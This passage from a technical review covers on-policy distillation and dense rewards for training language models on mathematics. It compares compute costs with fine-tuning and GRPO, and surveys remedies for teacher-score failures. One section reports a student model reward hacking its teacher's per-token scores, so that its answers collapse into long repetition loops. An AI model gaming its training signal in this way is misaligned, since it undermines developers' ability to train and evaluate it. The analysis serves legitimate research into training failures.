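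Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result with Qwen3-8B-Base. Fine-tuning the model on 400,000 prompts, with answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, brought its AIME 2024 score to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each.

To estimate how much less compute distillation needs, the company compared it with further fine-tuning. It didn't run that fine-tuning but extrapolated from earlier in training, when each doubling of the number of prompts had added roughly the same number of points. On that trend, the model would reach 70% at about 2 million prompts. The table gives the compute needed to go from 60% to 70%, in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

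| Method | Student's computation | Teacher's computation |
|---|---|---|
| More fine-tuning (extrapolated) | 15 | 34 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.82 | 0.84 |

If someone has already published the teacher's answers, further fine-tuning takes 15 units of compute, all for the student. Distillation takes 0.82 + 0.84 = 1.66 units, which is 9 times less. If the teacher still has to write the answers, fine-tuning takes 15 + 34 = 49 units, about 30 times more than distillation. The company also reports an 18-fold saving in GPU hours, because GPUs can score finished text in parallel, which adds little time. It calculated distillation's compute for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although it used an 8-billion-parameter one that worked slightly better.

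These savings apply only to the last ten points. The fine-tuning compute is four times that of the first 400,000 prompts, so it appears to cover only the 1.6 million extra prompts. Including the shared first stage in both totals reduces the saving to between 3.4 and 4.4 times. The extrapolation is also uncertain, because further fine-tuning might stall before 70%, making the real saving larger, or reach it with fewer prompts if the training text were better. Neither method's figure includes training the teacher.

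The comparison with reinforcement learning is even rougher. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that Qwen's 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning used about as much compute as fine-tuning on 2 million prompts, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how efficiently the fine-tuning would run.

The company also directly compared distillation with reinforcement learning. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's score in under ten steps. The company estimates that distillation needed 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because it could use smaller batches and shorter rollouts.

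In this experiment, reinforcement learning had to run first to produce the teacher. Reinforcement learning and distillation together used 1 to 2% more computation than reinforcement learning alone and reached the same accuracy. Distillation copied the solution with little computation but didn't reduce the computation needed to find it. Thinking Machines Lab similarly argues that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to searching for a good strategy, and that distillation can skip the search and learn only the final strategy.

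Per-token feedback trains faster partly because it provides more information. A verifier's 0 or 1 contains at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is, while a teacher scores every token. In one test, the company trained the student on a single mathematics prompt for 20 steps of 256 rollouts each, and the student came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024. With reinforcement learning, repeating one prompt often leads a model to memorise the answer. But the extra information describes the teacher's behaviour, so it helps only as far as the teacher is worth imitating.

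### Dense rewards at equal cost

Singh and colleagues tested dense rewards that need no teacher. Their main example was a Monte-Carlo reward. To compute it, they cut each rollout at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and used the share that reached the right answer as the value of that prefix. They credited each segment with the change in value from its start to its end, and added this credit to GRPO's advantage.

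Each rollout therefore needed 20 continuations. They were about half as long as a full rollout on average, so scoring one rollout took about as many tokens as generating ten more rollouts. Continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. A budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed about 50 updates with the Monte-Carlo reward and 584 with plain GRPO.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH problems, training with the Monte-Carlo reward gave accuracy 1.5 points higher than GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points lower after the same number of tokens. The researchers then repeated the comparison with new random seeds and tried versions that needed less compute. The table shows each reward's accuracy minus GRPO's, in points.

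| Dense reward | Equal tokens | Equal GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in predicted value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, prediction subtracted from final reward | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The gap between the Monte-Carlo reward and GRPO is smaller at equal GPU time than at equal token count, because the Monte-Carlo continuations are scored but not trained on. For the same number of tokens, the Monte-Carlo reward took 0.14 hours and GRPO took 0.43 hours.

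The 14-point deficit is not evidence against distillation or log-ratio rewards, because the Monte-Carlo reward doesn't use token likelihoods and none of the study's dense rewards came from a teacher's token probabilities. The Monte-Carlo reward also needs generated continuations, which are its largest use of compute. A log-probability score doesn't need them, because a teacher or reference model only has to process the finished rollout once.

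The critic is closer to a log-probability score in the compute it needs, because it is a simple regression that predicts success from the policy's internal state at each cut without generating any text. It explained only about a quarter of the variation in how promising the prefixes were, but it roughly tied with GRPO at equal tokens. Computing and fitting it added nearly a quarter to the training time, so it fell slightly behind at equal GPU time. Avoiding continuations therefore removes most of the deficit but doesn't by itself improve on GRPO.

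The GPU-time figures in the table come from the moment when the faster method used up its tokens, so they could miss a later recovery. In another study, with longer answers, Singh and colleagues gave each dense reward as much time as GRPO needed to use its whole budget:

- The Monte-Carlo reward trailed by 3.3 points with four continuations per cut and by 1.1 with one, a difference small enough to be noise.
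- A variant of a published method called VinePPO, which takes several optimiser steps on each batch, also trailed by 1.1 points.
- A version that also trained on the continuations trailed by 5.2 points, because each update took 45 seconds instead of 6.

The study covers models with up to 4 billion parameters and mathematics problems with numeric answers. Before training, 73% of the model's answers hit the 380-token limit, so part of what it learned was to finish within it. Doubling the limit reduced the deficit at equal tokens to 6.6 points. The researchers adapted earlier methods to their own set-up instead of reproducing them. VinePPO's developers, who sampled nine continuations at every reasoning step, had reported better results than with GRPO.

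An existing process reward model also removes the need for continuations, but using its scores as rewards can harm training. In a small pilot, Singh and colleagues replaced the verifier with step scores from a frozen 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell to 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for GRPO, and the policy stopped putting its final answers in the required box. Adding the verifier's reward didn't prevent the collapse. When they subtracted the same model's predictions from the final reward as a baseline, training matched GRPO. The step scores had replaced the goal of training, whereas a baseline that depends only on the prefix doesn't change it.

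Singh and colleagues found that the extra computation was better used to choose which problems to train on. They used a critic to pick problems that the model had about a 50% chance of solving, so that fewer groups of answers would be all correct or all incorrect. With the same number of tokens, Qwen3-0.6B gained 1.7 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 0.8, but four other models showed no significant gain. On Qwen3-0.6B, most of the lead disappeared at twice the budget, and GRPO with the doubled learning rate did just as well.

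### Testing a reward without training on it

Full training runs are expensive, so researchers sometimes check whether a reward would push the model in the right direction. Singh and colleagues took fixed batches of rollouts and used separate continuations to estimate the gradient that would raise accuracy fastest. They measured the cosine between this reference gradient and each reward's update. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Before the comparison, they removed any part that could come from giving whole rollouts different weights, because that part doesn't require token-level scores.

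The Monte-Carlo reward had a cosine of 0.84. The log-ratio between the policy and its reference model, used as a reward in the style of PRIME, had a cosine of −0.01, the same as Monte-Carlo scores shuffled within each rollout. So in this test, the log-ratio identified helpful steps no better than random scores.

Singh and colleagues used the policy in place of the separate reward model that PRIME trains on the verifier's results, so their experiment doesn't test PRIME itself. In theory, the policy's log-ratios give each step the right credit once the policy is optimal, but not necessarily before then. The result is a good reason not to use this untrained log-ratio as a step score, but it doesn't show that PRIME's reward model or a teacher would do equally badly. It also comes from only four measurements on one small model.

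A high cosine doesn't guarantee successful training either. When Singh and colleagues gave the Monte-Carlo reward a large weight, its cosine stayed above 0.96 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as with a small weight, which suggests the policy was over-optimising the reward. The probe measures the direction of one small step, but training takes many steps and each one changes the policy.

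The researchers also tried a gradient test that accounts for noise and the number of tokens used. It ranked the three versions of the Monte-Carlo reward correctly, but it overestimated final accuracy for all five rewards in the table by 0.8 to 1.8 points. Such a test can rule out a very inefficient reward, but it can't confirm a gain of a point or two. The same caution applies to the weak alignment that *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* found between self-distillation and the reward's policy gradient.

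### The step credit already in GRPO

Plain GRPO already assigns some step-level credit, because updates from rollouts that share a prefix partly cancel on the shared tokens, as in the earlier example of 3 + 4 × 2. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that the combined update is the same as if each shared token had received the average final reward of the rollouts that share it.

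In that example, only rollout A is right, and rollout B goes wrong at its last token. These are the effective advantages of rollout B's tokens:

| Tokens in rollout B | Rollouts that share them | Average reward | Effective advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 2 =" | A, B and D | 0.33 | +0.19 |
| "8", then "3 + 8 =" | A and B | 0.50 | +0.58 |
| "12" | B only | 0 | −0.58 |

The formula gives every token in rollout B an advantage of −0.58, but the combined updates from the group make B's correct steps more likely and only the wrong "12" less likely. The Monte-Carlo reward makes a similar estimate by generating extra continuations from a prefix. Where rollouts overlap, GRPO gets this estimate without generating any extra continuations.

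The proof assumes that the loss weights every token in the group equally and that the optimiser takes one step per batch. How useful the hidden credit is depends on how much the rollouts overlap. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found some overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six rollouts, and in every group of 36. A group counts even if only two of its rollouts share their first few words, so these figures don't show that GRPO can usually identify a decisive step. The share of tokens in overlapping prefixes rose during training as the model's answers became more alike.

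Sullivan and Koller also argue that GRPO gives too much weight to common prefixes. If three rollouts share an opening and two of them fail badly, the opening can get a negative advantage even if the third is the best in the group. The update then applies that penalty three times. Their method, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it. In rollout B, the token "8" would then contribute +0.58 once instead of twice.

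Dividing in this way changes the objective, because an ordinary policy gradient is supposed to weight a step in proportion to how often the policy takes it. The correction therefore has to be justified by results. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, λ-GRPO averaged 55.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.4% for GRPO. With a KL penalty, the scores were 57.4% and 53.9%. The model scored 51.8% before this training, so GRPO without the penalty made it worse and was a weak baseline. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, λ-GRPO gained 1.6 points without the penalty and lost 0.2 with it.

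### Final rewards for exploring, teacher scores for copying

If final rewards are good for finding solutions and teacher scores are good for copying them, a developer can use each to train a different model. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, using a fixed set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers. To get the best possible Qwen3-1.7B, they compared training it directly with GRPO to training an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same problems and then distilling that model into the small one.

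In the first stage of distillation, the student learned from the teacher's rollouts through forward KL, which raised the probability of tokens that the student rarely wrote. It then learned from its own rollouts through reverse KL. The table shows the small model's accuracy in per cent, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| How the small model learned | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
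| Direct GRPO | 75.9 | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| From the 8B teacher as released | 71.5 | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| From the 8B teacher after supervised fine-tuning | 76.9 | 22.1 | 17.6 |
| From the 8B teacher after GRPO | 79.3 | 25.2 | 20.2 |

The same distillation process did worse than direct GRPO with the original teacher and better with the GRPO-trained one. A larger teacher was therefore not enough unless it had first improved on this kind of problem. The same was true of a 14-billion-parameter teacher, which gave 72.8% on MATH-500 before GRPO and 78.6% after it. Once both teachers had trained with GRPO, the 14-billion-parameter one was no better than the smaller one.

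The teacher's size still mattered up to a point. When the teacher was another 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the student reached only 76.5%. Sang and colleagues argue that a larger model can learn more from sparse rewards because it finds good solutions more often. Direct GRPO brought the 8-billion-parameter model to 88.4% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

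The result was similar in two other model families. A Llama student with 8 billion parameters scored 59.8% on MATH-500 after direct GRPO, 55.4% after learning from the original 70-billion-parameter teacher, and 62.1% after learning from the same teacher trained with GRPO. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the corresponding scores for a Qwen2.5 student were 87.9%, 87.5% and 91.2%.

Both stages of distillation seemed to help. Leaving out the first lowered the small Qwen3 model's MATH-500 score from 79.3% to 77.6%, and leaving out the second lowered it to 76.0%. The reported error margins cover variation between test problems but not between repeated training runs, so the 1.7-point drop from leaving out the first stage is uncertain.

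This approach needs fewer labelled problems but more computation. Direct GRPO on the small model took about 50 GPU hours, and going through the 8-billion-parameter teacher took about four times as many. The teacher also generated 1.5 million rollouts, which the researchers list separately. Running GRPO on the small model for about four times as long raised its MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 76.1%, so more time alone didn't close the gap. A developer with plenty of labelled problems and few GPUs might still prefer to train the small model directly.

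In Qwen3, the teacher was already available, so the compute comparison left out its training. Including that training reverses the result. Training a teacher can still be worthwhile if labelled problems are scarce or if several students will learn from it.

### Combining the two kinds of feedback

A student that has learned from a teacher can still benefit from a final reward. Sang and colleagues used half of their problems to train the teacher and distil it into the student, then trained the student with GRPO on the other half. The student's MATH-500 score rose from 75.4% to 78.5%. Reusing the first half for GRPO raised it to only 75.7%, so the gain came from new problems, not extra updates. Using all the problems to train and distil the teacher gave 79.3%, which suggests that how the problems are divided between teacher and student matters less than training the teacher first.

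Other methods combine the two signals in a single update. The simplest is to add the teacher's log-ratio to the verifier's advantage, as Xiaomi did. In RLSD, which *H²SD* (2026) describes, the final reward determines whether tokens become more or less likely, and the teacher affects only how much each token's probability changes.

Rollout C for 3 + 4 × 2 shows the difference. Its mistake is the opening "3". For the last column, suppose the teacher gives the "3" a weight of 2 and the other two tokens a weight of 0.5 each.

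| Token | Final reward only | Teacher only | Sum of both | Reward weighted by teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | −0.58 | −2.48 | −3.06 | −1.16 |
| "7" | −0.58 | +0.01 | −0.57 | −0.29 |
| "14" | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.29 |

Adding the teacher's token scores to the final reward puts most of the penalty on the mistake, but a high enough score could also raise the probability of a token in a wrong answer. Using the scores to weight the reward instead prevents this, although the teacher can still give too much weight to the wrong tokens.

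*H²SD* also describes SRPO, which uses GRPO for successful rollouts and self-distillation for failed ones. In SRPO, rollout C would get only the teacher's scores. Unlike Liu and colleagues' method, which applies self-distillation only to successful rollouts, SRPO can learn from a group in which every rollout failed, provided the teacher has extra information about the problem.

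## Why can a student follow its teacher's scores and get worse?

Thinking Machines Lab describes reverse KL as "unhackable", unlike most reward models, which a policy can learn to exploit. By this it means only that low KL always goes with a high probability of behaviour that is desirable "from the teacher model's point of view". Training compares the two models one token at a time, on prefixes that the student wrote, so the student can improve its scores with text that the teacher can easily predict from those prefixes but would almost never produce. The guarantee would be strong if training compared whole responses, because a student that matched the teacher's distribution over responses would write just as the teacher does.

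### A successful run and a collapsed one

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a run that worked with one that didn't. In the successful run, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning. In the unsuccessful run, the teacher was Qwen3-4B, and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model straight from pre-training. Both runs used the sampled-token version of distillation for 100 rounds. The table shows results on AIME competition problems from 2024 to 2026.

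| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Answers that hit the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run: teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Collapsed run: teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
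| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose even in the collapsed run, so a developer who tracked only accuracy might have thought training was working slowly. The loss levelled off as smoothly as in the successful run, so it wouldn't have revealed the collapse either. In both runs, the student's answers to a given problem became more alike, and the original student would have assigned high probability to the final student's answers. Training had amplified text the student could already write, which was correct reasoning in the successful run and mostly long, unfinished rambling in the collapsed one.

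### Solving the same problems more often

To test whether the student in the successful run had learned to solve anything new, Cui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of the 90 AIME problems from the student before and after training. They repeated the comparison with a second teacher, which, like the first, was the student model after reinforcement learning. The trained students were clearly ahead with a single attempt, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts grew and was gone at 256.

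Across the two teachers, ten cases remained in which only the trained student had solved the problem. The researchers drew 768 more answers from the original student for these problems, and it produced a correct solution in seven cases. In two others, they found correct solutions that the automatic checker had missed. In the last case, the trained student had reached the right number through invalid reasoning.

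This search could only favour the original student, because the trained students got no extra attempts at the problems they had missed. The original student could solve 73 problems and the trained ones 65 and 63, but the researchers acknowledge that these counts overstate the difference. Both teachers were also derived from the student, so they may have had few entirely new skills to pass on.

A solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts has little practical use, though. Training with the first teacher raised the success rate on 91% of the problems that the original student could solve at all, and the average gain on those problems was 22.6 points. Training with the second raised the rate on 84% of them, with an average gain of 14.7 points.

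### How a loop earns a high score

The teacher in the collapsed run gave its best scores to repetitive text, even though it never repeated itself severely and only 2% of its own answers hit the length limit. Cui and colleagues ranked the original student's answers by their average log-ratio of teacher to student and split them into ten groups. In the successful run, answers in the higher-scoring groups were shorter and more often correct. In the collapsed run, almost none of the highest-scoring answers were correct, and answers became longer and more repetitive as the score rose. The student had not yet been distilled, so the teacher's scores were biased from the start. Larger Qwen3 teachers, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, led to a similar failure.

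A teacher can give a high score to text it would not write, because it scores each token given what the student has already written. For example, the teacher almost never starts repeating a line in a loop, but once the student has repeated one twenty times, both models predict another repetition with near certainty. The log-ratio of their probabilities is then close to zero, which is a good score because most log-ratios on a student's text are negative.

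As a hypothetical example, compare these two answers:

| Answer | Log-ratios | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coherent attempt | 500 tokens at −0.3 | −150 | −0.3 |
| A loop | 100 tokens at −0.3, one at −6 that starts the loop, 7,900 at −0.001 | −43.9 | −0.0055 |

If the student starts such a loop in 4% of its answers, a log-ratio of −6 means the teacher would start one in 0.01% of its own. The loop still scores far better than the coherent attempt.

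The token that starts the loop gets a large penalty, which should discourage it, but Cui and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of each answer so that long and short answers count equally. In the example, this divides the penalty of −6 by 8,001, so it has about as much influence as one ordinary token of the coherent attempt. Training pushes down the probability of both answers, but pushes much harder on the coherent one, so probability moves towards the loop.

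Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, and one of their measurements supports the term. They took the 10% of the original student's answers that the teacher scored highest and the 10% it scored lowest, and measured how training changed the log-probabilities the student gave them. The change favoured the high-scoring answers in both runs, by 0.07 in the successful run and by about 26 in the collapsed one, so the student that failed had learned the teacher's preferences far more thoroughly.

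### Keeping the loops out of training

If the fault lies in how the teacher scores certain text, excluding that text from the loss should help even with the same teacher. Cui and colleagues repeated the failing run but ignored the loss on every answer that reached the length limit. The student began to degenerate as before, then recovered. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four competition sets, where the student started at 1.44%.

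| Teacher | All answers | Unfinished answers masked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.16 | 13.24 | +3.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.41 | 10.92 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.49 | 13.07 | +2.58 |

With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, accuracy fell by one answer out of 120 on one of the four sets and by two on another. With Qwen3-4B, only about a tenth of the sampled answers affected the update after masking, but accuracy still rose, so most of the generated text had been useless or harmful for training.

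A supervised warm-up worked better. The student first trained on 200,000 answers written by the teacher, and distillation then brought it to 16.38%. After the warm-up it rarely wrote loops, so there were few for the teacher's scores to reward. It also started distillation from a higher level, so avoiding the collapse explains only part of its 6.22-point lead over the run without a warm-up.

Masking by length can't catch bad text that ends before the limit. The researchers present both interventions mainly as tests of their explanation, and they worked only with small models on mathematics.

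### A stronger teacher that teaches nothing

Li and colleagues first reported the collapse that Cui and colleagues reproduced. They blame such failures on a mismatch between how the student and teacher reason. They measure the match by how much the two models' most likely next tokens overlap after the same prefix. This overlap rose from about 72% to above 91% in one successful run but barely changed in failing runs.

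One of their failures involved no loops. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same model as in Cui and colleagues' successful run. It closed more than 80% of the gap in accuracy when the teacher was a version of itself trained further with RL. It didn't improve when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model from its own family, even though that model scored slightly higher than the RL-trained version.

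A reverse experiment suggests why. Distilling the RL-trained model towards its own earlier version had erased its gains, as described in the account of restoring lost skills. Li and colleagues then replaced that teacher with the 7-billion-parameter model. Although the new teacher scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to the same level along nearly the same path. On the student's prefixes, the small and large models of this family apparently gave almost the same guidance. Training on the large model's scores could therefore teach the original small model little, because those scores favoured what it already did.

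A 7-billion-parameter teacher that had gone through further reinforcement learning produced much larger gains. Sang and colleagues likewise found that a larger teacher helped only after it had trained on the relevant kind of problem. A benchmark score measures how well a teacher answers questions, not whether its token probabilities differ from the student's in a useful way.

The unhelpful teacher's scores still contained information about correctness. Li and colleagues averaged the log-ratios over each answer and found that a randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. This failure therefore differs from the collapse, in which loops got the highest scores. Li and colleagues suggest that the 7-billion-parameter teacher's scores pushed in different directions at different tokens and partly cancelled out.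 The gradients in that run were smaller even though the scores became larger, which fits this explanation, but they didn't test it directly.

Presenting the same problems in the prompt format from the teacher's own training was an easy way to improve the match, and it raised accuracy on all three benchmarks. Using the teacher's own training problems also helped, but it made the student's distributions much narrower, so the paper recommends mixing in other problems.

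### Guidance that fades along the answer

The longer the student writes, the further its text can drift from anything the teacher would write. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them at different points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's continuation was right 37 percentage points more often than the student's after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more often after 16,000. Answers that long probably come from hard problems or have already gone wrong, so the teacher's advantage may shrink more slowly in ordinary answers.

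The same pattern appeared in training. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens per answer worked best, while very short limits gave the student too little to learn from. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, accuracy stalled or fell. In the run with the longest limit, the student's entropy first rose sharply at the end of its answers, and the instability then spread towards the beginning.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of early and late tokens by applying the loss to only part of each answer. The student was Qwen3-0.6B, and the teacher had 4 billion parameters. Training on the first 30% of the tokens worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on the last 30% taught the student almost nothing.

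Their explanation starts from the observation that distillation doesn't move the student far. By the time accuracy stopped improving, the reverse KL per token had fallen by only about 20%. If the student can move only a limited distance from its current distribution π, the best it can do is

q(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−α) π_T(y)^α,

where π_T is the teacher and α is between 0 and 1. Responses that the teacher finds very improbable have little weight in this target. Once the student has written an opening that the teacher would avoid, feedback on the rest of the answer is mostly wasted effort.

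Xie and colleagues therefore multiply each token's advantage by

wₜ = 1 + 0.5 × (1 − Dₜ/D),

where Dₜ is the sum of the absolute log-ratios before token t and D is the sum over the answer. The first token has a weight of 1.5, and the weight falls towards 1 as disagreement accumulates. With Qwen3-4B as the student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 42.4% to 49.3% after ten steps. At the end of training the difference was much smaller, 49.7% against 48.0%, and the average gain over five mathematics and programming benchmarks was 1.8 points. The weighting mostly makes learning faster.

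Deng and colleagues had found the opposite with a verifier's reward, where emphasising late tokens helped more. Both results can be right, because a verifier's result is as reliable for the last token as for the first, while the reliability of a teacher's scores depends on how familiar the prefix is to the teacher.

### When the prefix has already gone wrong

*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a more specific problem called prefix failure. A prefix has failed if it contains an error and no continuation can reach the right answer without correcting the error. The teacher can then reasonably either continue in a way that is consistent with the flawed text or begin a correction with a word such as "Wait".

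In rollout C for 3 + 4 × 2, suppose the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.4 after "3 + 4 = 7". A complete correction would then continue with something like "multiplication comes first". But the student's text continues with "7 × 2", and the teacher can only score what comes next in that text. At each new position it may favour "Wait" again, after even more wrong working. The student is repeatedly encouraged to start a correction but gets no feedback on how to finish one. This happens even with a perfect teacher, because the problem comes from the prefixes.

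Changing the direction of the KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. Reverse KL gives little weight to "Wait" if the student seldom writes it. Forward KL gives it a lot of weight, but Jiang and colleagues warn that forcing such unfamiliar tokens on a student can destabilise training. Reweighting or capping the loss changes how strongly the student learns from each position, but it still learns from the same positions.

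Their remedy is to have the teacher read the student's answer and write an improved version, which distillation then uses in place of the original. Qwen3-8B had failed 23 AMOBench problems in all 16 attempts. After self-distillation, in which the teacher also had the reference solution, it learned to solve 9 of them, nearly twice as many as with the best method that used the original answers. Cui and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a model that fails a problem 16 times may still be able to solve it. The method's gains were more consistent in mathematics than in programming.

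Rewriting also loses some of the advantages of on-policy distillation, because the teacher has to generate text and the student no longer trains on exactly what it wrote. The method's only formal requirement is that the student give the rewritten answer a probability above zero. A softmax does this for any text, so the requirement excludes no rewrite, and how familiar the new text is to the student depends on how lightly the teacher edits.

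### The noise of a single token

*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defends the use of only a token's own score in its update, as sampled-token distillation does. It proves that the worst-case bound on the gradient's variance then grows with the square of the answer's length, T. If each update also includes the sum of all later scores, the bound grows with T⁴, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16 instead of 4. The proof assumes bounded scores and gradients, and the actual variance may be lower than the bound, but a small simulation also became noisier and less stable as later scores counted for more.

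One criticism of this training is that it relies on a single token at each position. When OpenThinker3-7B was distilled into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, most sampled tokens got a negative score. The few positive ones then had a large influence, and these could be filler words. The teacher also kept giving high probability to the student's tokens inside repetition loops. Mismatched tokenizers led to penalties for correct text, such as the marker that opens a stretch of reasoning.

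Fu and colleagues instead use a rescaled top-K loss over the teacher's most likely tokens. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks. The mixed run alternated between mathematics and a task in which the model acts in a simulated household.

| Method | Mathematics only | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Sampled token | 36.4 | 34.8 |
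| Sampled token, special tokens masked | 40.7 | 36.6 |
| Top-K | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Top-K, special tokens masked | 41.5 | 38.6 |

The paper's headline gain of 19.8% is relative. The score rose 6.9 points, from 34.8 to 41.7. With mathematics only, top-K matching gained 5.3 points, but ignoring the problematic special tokens had already gained 4.3, so most of the deficit there came from the mismatch between tokens rather than sampling noise.

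This helps explain why Li and colleagues found no such benefit. Their teacher was derived from the student and split text into tokens the same way, and the sampled-token version did about as well as matching 4, 16 or 64 tokens. The only clearly worse version matched just the single most likely token.

*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another limit of scoring one token. A penalty makes a wrong token less likely without making the right one much more likely. Suppose the student gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9, a second wrong token 0.0999 and the right one 0.0001. If it writes the first and gets an advantage of −3, the logits of the three tokens change in proportion to −0.3, +0.2997 and +0.0003, so almost all of the increase goes to the second wrong token.

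The problem is worst for weak students, which give the right token very little probability. After a short supervised warm-up, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 36.5% on three competition sets, and sampled-token distillation lowered that to 34.8%. After a longer warm-up, the same method raised the average from 45.9% to 49.3%.

Jia and colleagues keep the usual update for tokens with a positive advantage. At all other positions, they use forward KL over the teacher's most likely tokens, which raises the right token's logit in proportion to the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities. With this combination, the weaker student scored 43.1% and the stronger one 53.4%. Using forward KL at every token gave 40.9% and 49.7%, so most of the weaker student's gain came from switching to forward KL, while the stronger student benefited mainly from combining the two updates.

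### Teachers that are unsure

A teacher may also spread its probability over several good continuations. Reverse KL allows the student to settle on a few of them, and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) measured how much variety the student loses. On AIME problems, 18.5% of the tokens from the teacher, Qwen3-8B, had an entropy of at least 1 nat, compared with 6.8% for the student.

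They also ran a simulation with 80 possible tokens and no text. The student could sample only from its ten most likely tokens and learned from the log-ratio at each step. With a confident teacher, the student's top choice changed about 7 times during training. With an uncertain teacher, it changed 84 times, and the set of ten kept changing throughout. Part of this instability is harmless, because two of the leading tokens differed in probability by a factor of only 1.2 under the uncertain teacher, compared with 1.9 under the confident one, so small fluctuations could swap them.

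The method adds forward KL to the usual loss wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. The table shows its gains over ordinary on-policy distillation, in points, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Average accuracy of 8 attempts | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | +1.16 | +1.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +0.99 | +2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +1.80 | +5.05 |

The larger gains in pass@8 are what one would expect from a student that keeps more alternatives available.

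### Gradients without a bound

Several of these remedies add forward KL, and there is a mathematical reason why it is more stable. At any prefix, its gradient on a token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which always lies between −1 and 1. With reverse KL, the gradient on the logit of token v is

π(v) [ln (π(v)/π_T(v)) − KL(π‖π_T)].

With reverse KL, the gradient on token v's logit grows without limit as the teacher's probability for v approaches zero. Suppose there are two tokens and the student gives each a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives the first token a probability of one in a million, the gradient on its logit is 3.5. At one in a trillion, it is 6.9. With forward KL, it is 0.5 in both cases.

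Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, formalize this as a theorem about the source of the training text. If two sources produce similar prefixes, the forward-KL updates from them are also similar, as long as the network's logits don't change too sharply with its parameters. No general bound of this kind exists for reverse KL, because a single prefix where the models disagree strongly can change the update by any amount.

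Their experiments fit the theorem. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They trained on text from either the student or the teacher, each at two learning rates. With forward KL, average accuracy was 71 to 73% in all four combinations. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35 to 72%. When they removed the usual cap on gradient size, reverse KL got much worse, while forward KL continued to work.

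The student's own text still matters. On a harder version of the arithmetic task, students trained on their own text did 10 to 15% better with either direction of KL. The answers in the main experiments also averaged only about 100 tokens, so errors had little room to accumulate. On mathematics problems with longer answers, reverse KL on the student's text had the highest accuracy, though the researchers ran each condition only once.

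### Letting a verifier overrule the teacher

All the remedies so far assume that the teacher's scores are worth following in at least part of the answer. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a verifier to check this assumption separately for each prompt. It adds up the teacher's log-ratios over each rollout in a group and computes the correlation between these totals and the verifier's scores. A positive correlation means that the teacher tends to favour right answers, so training reinforces its preferences. If the correlation is negative, training pushes against them.

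For example, suppose the teacher's totals for rollouts A to D of 3 + 4 × 2 are −10, −4, −6 and −8. Only A is right, and it has the lowest total, so the correlation is −0.77. Multiplying the standardised totals by this number gives these advantages:

| Rollout | Verifier | Teacher's total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
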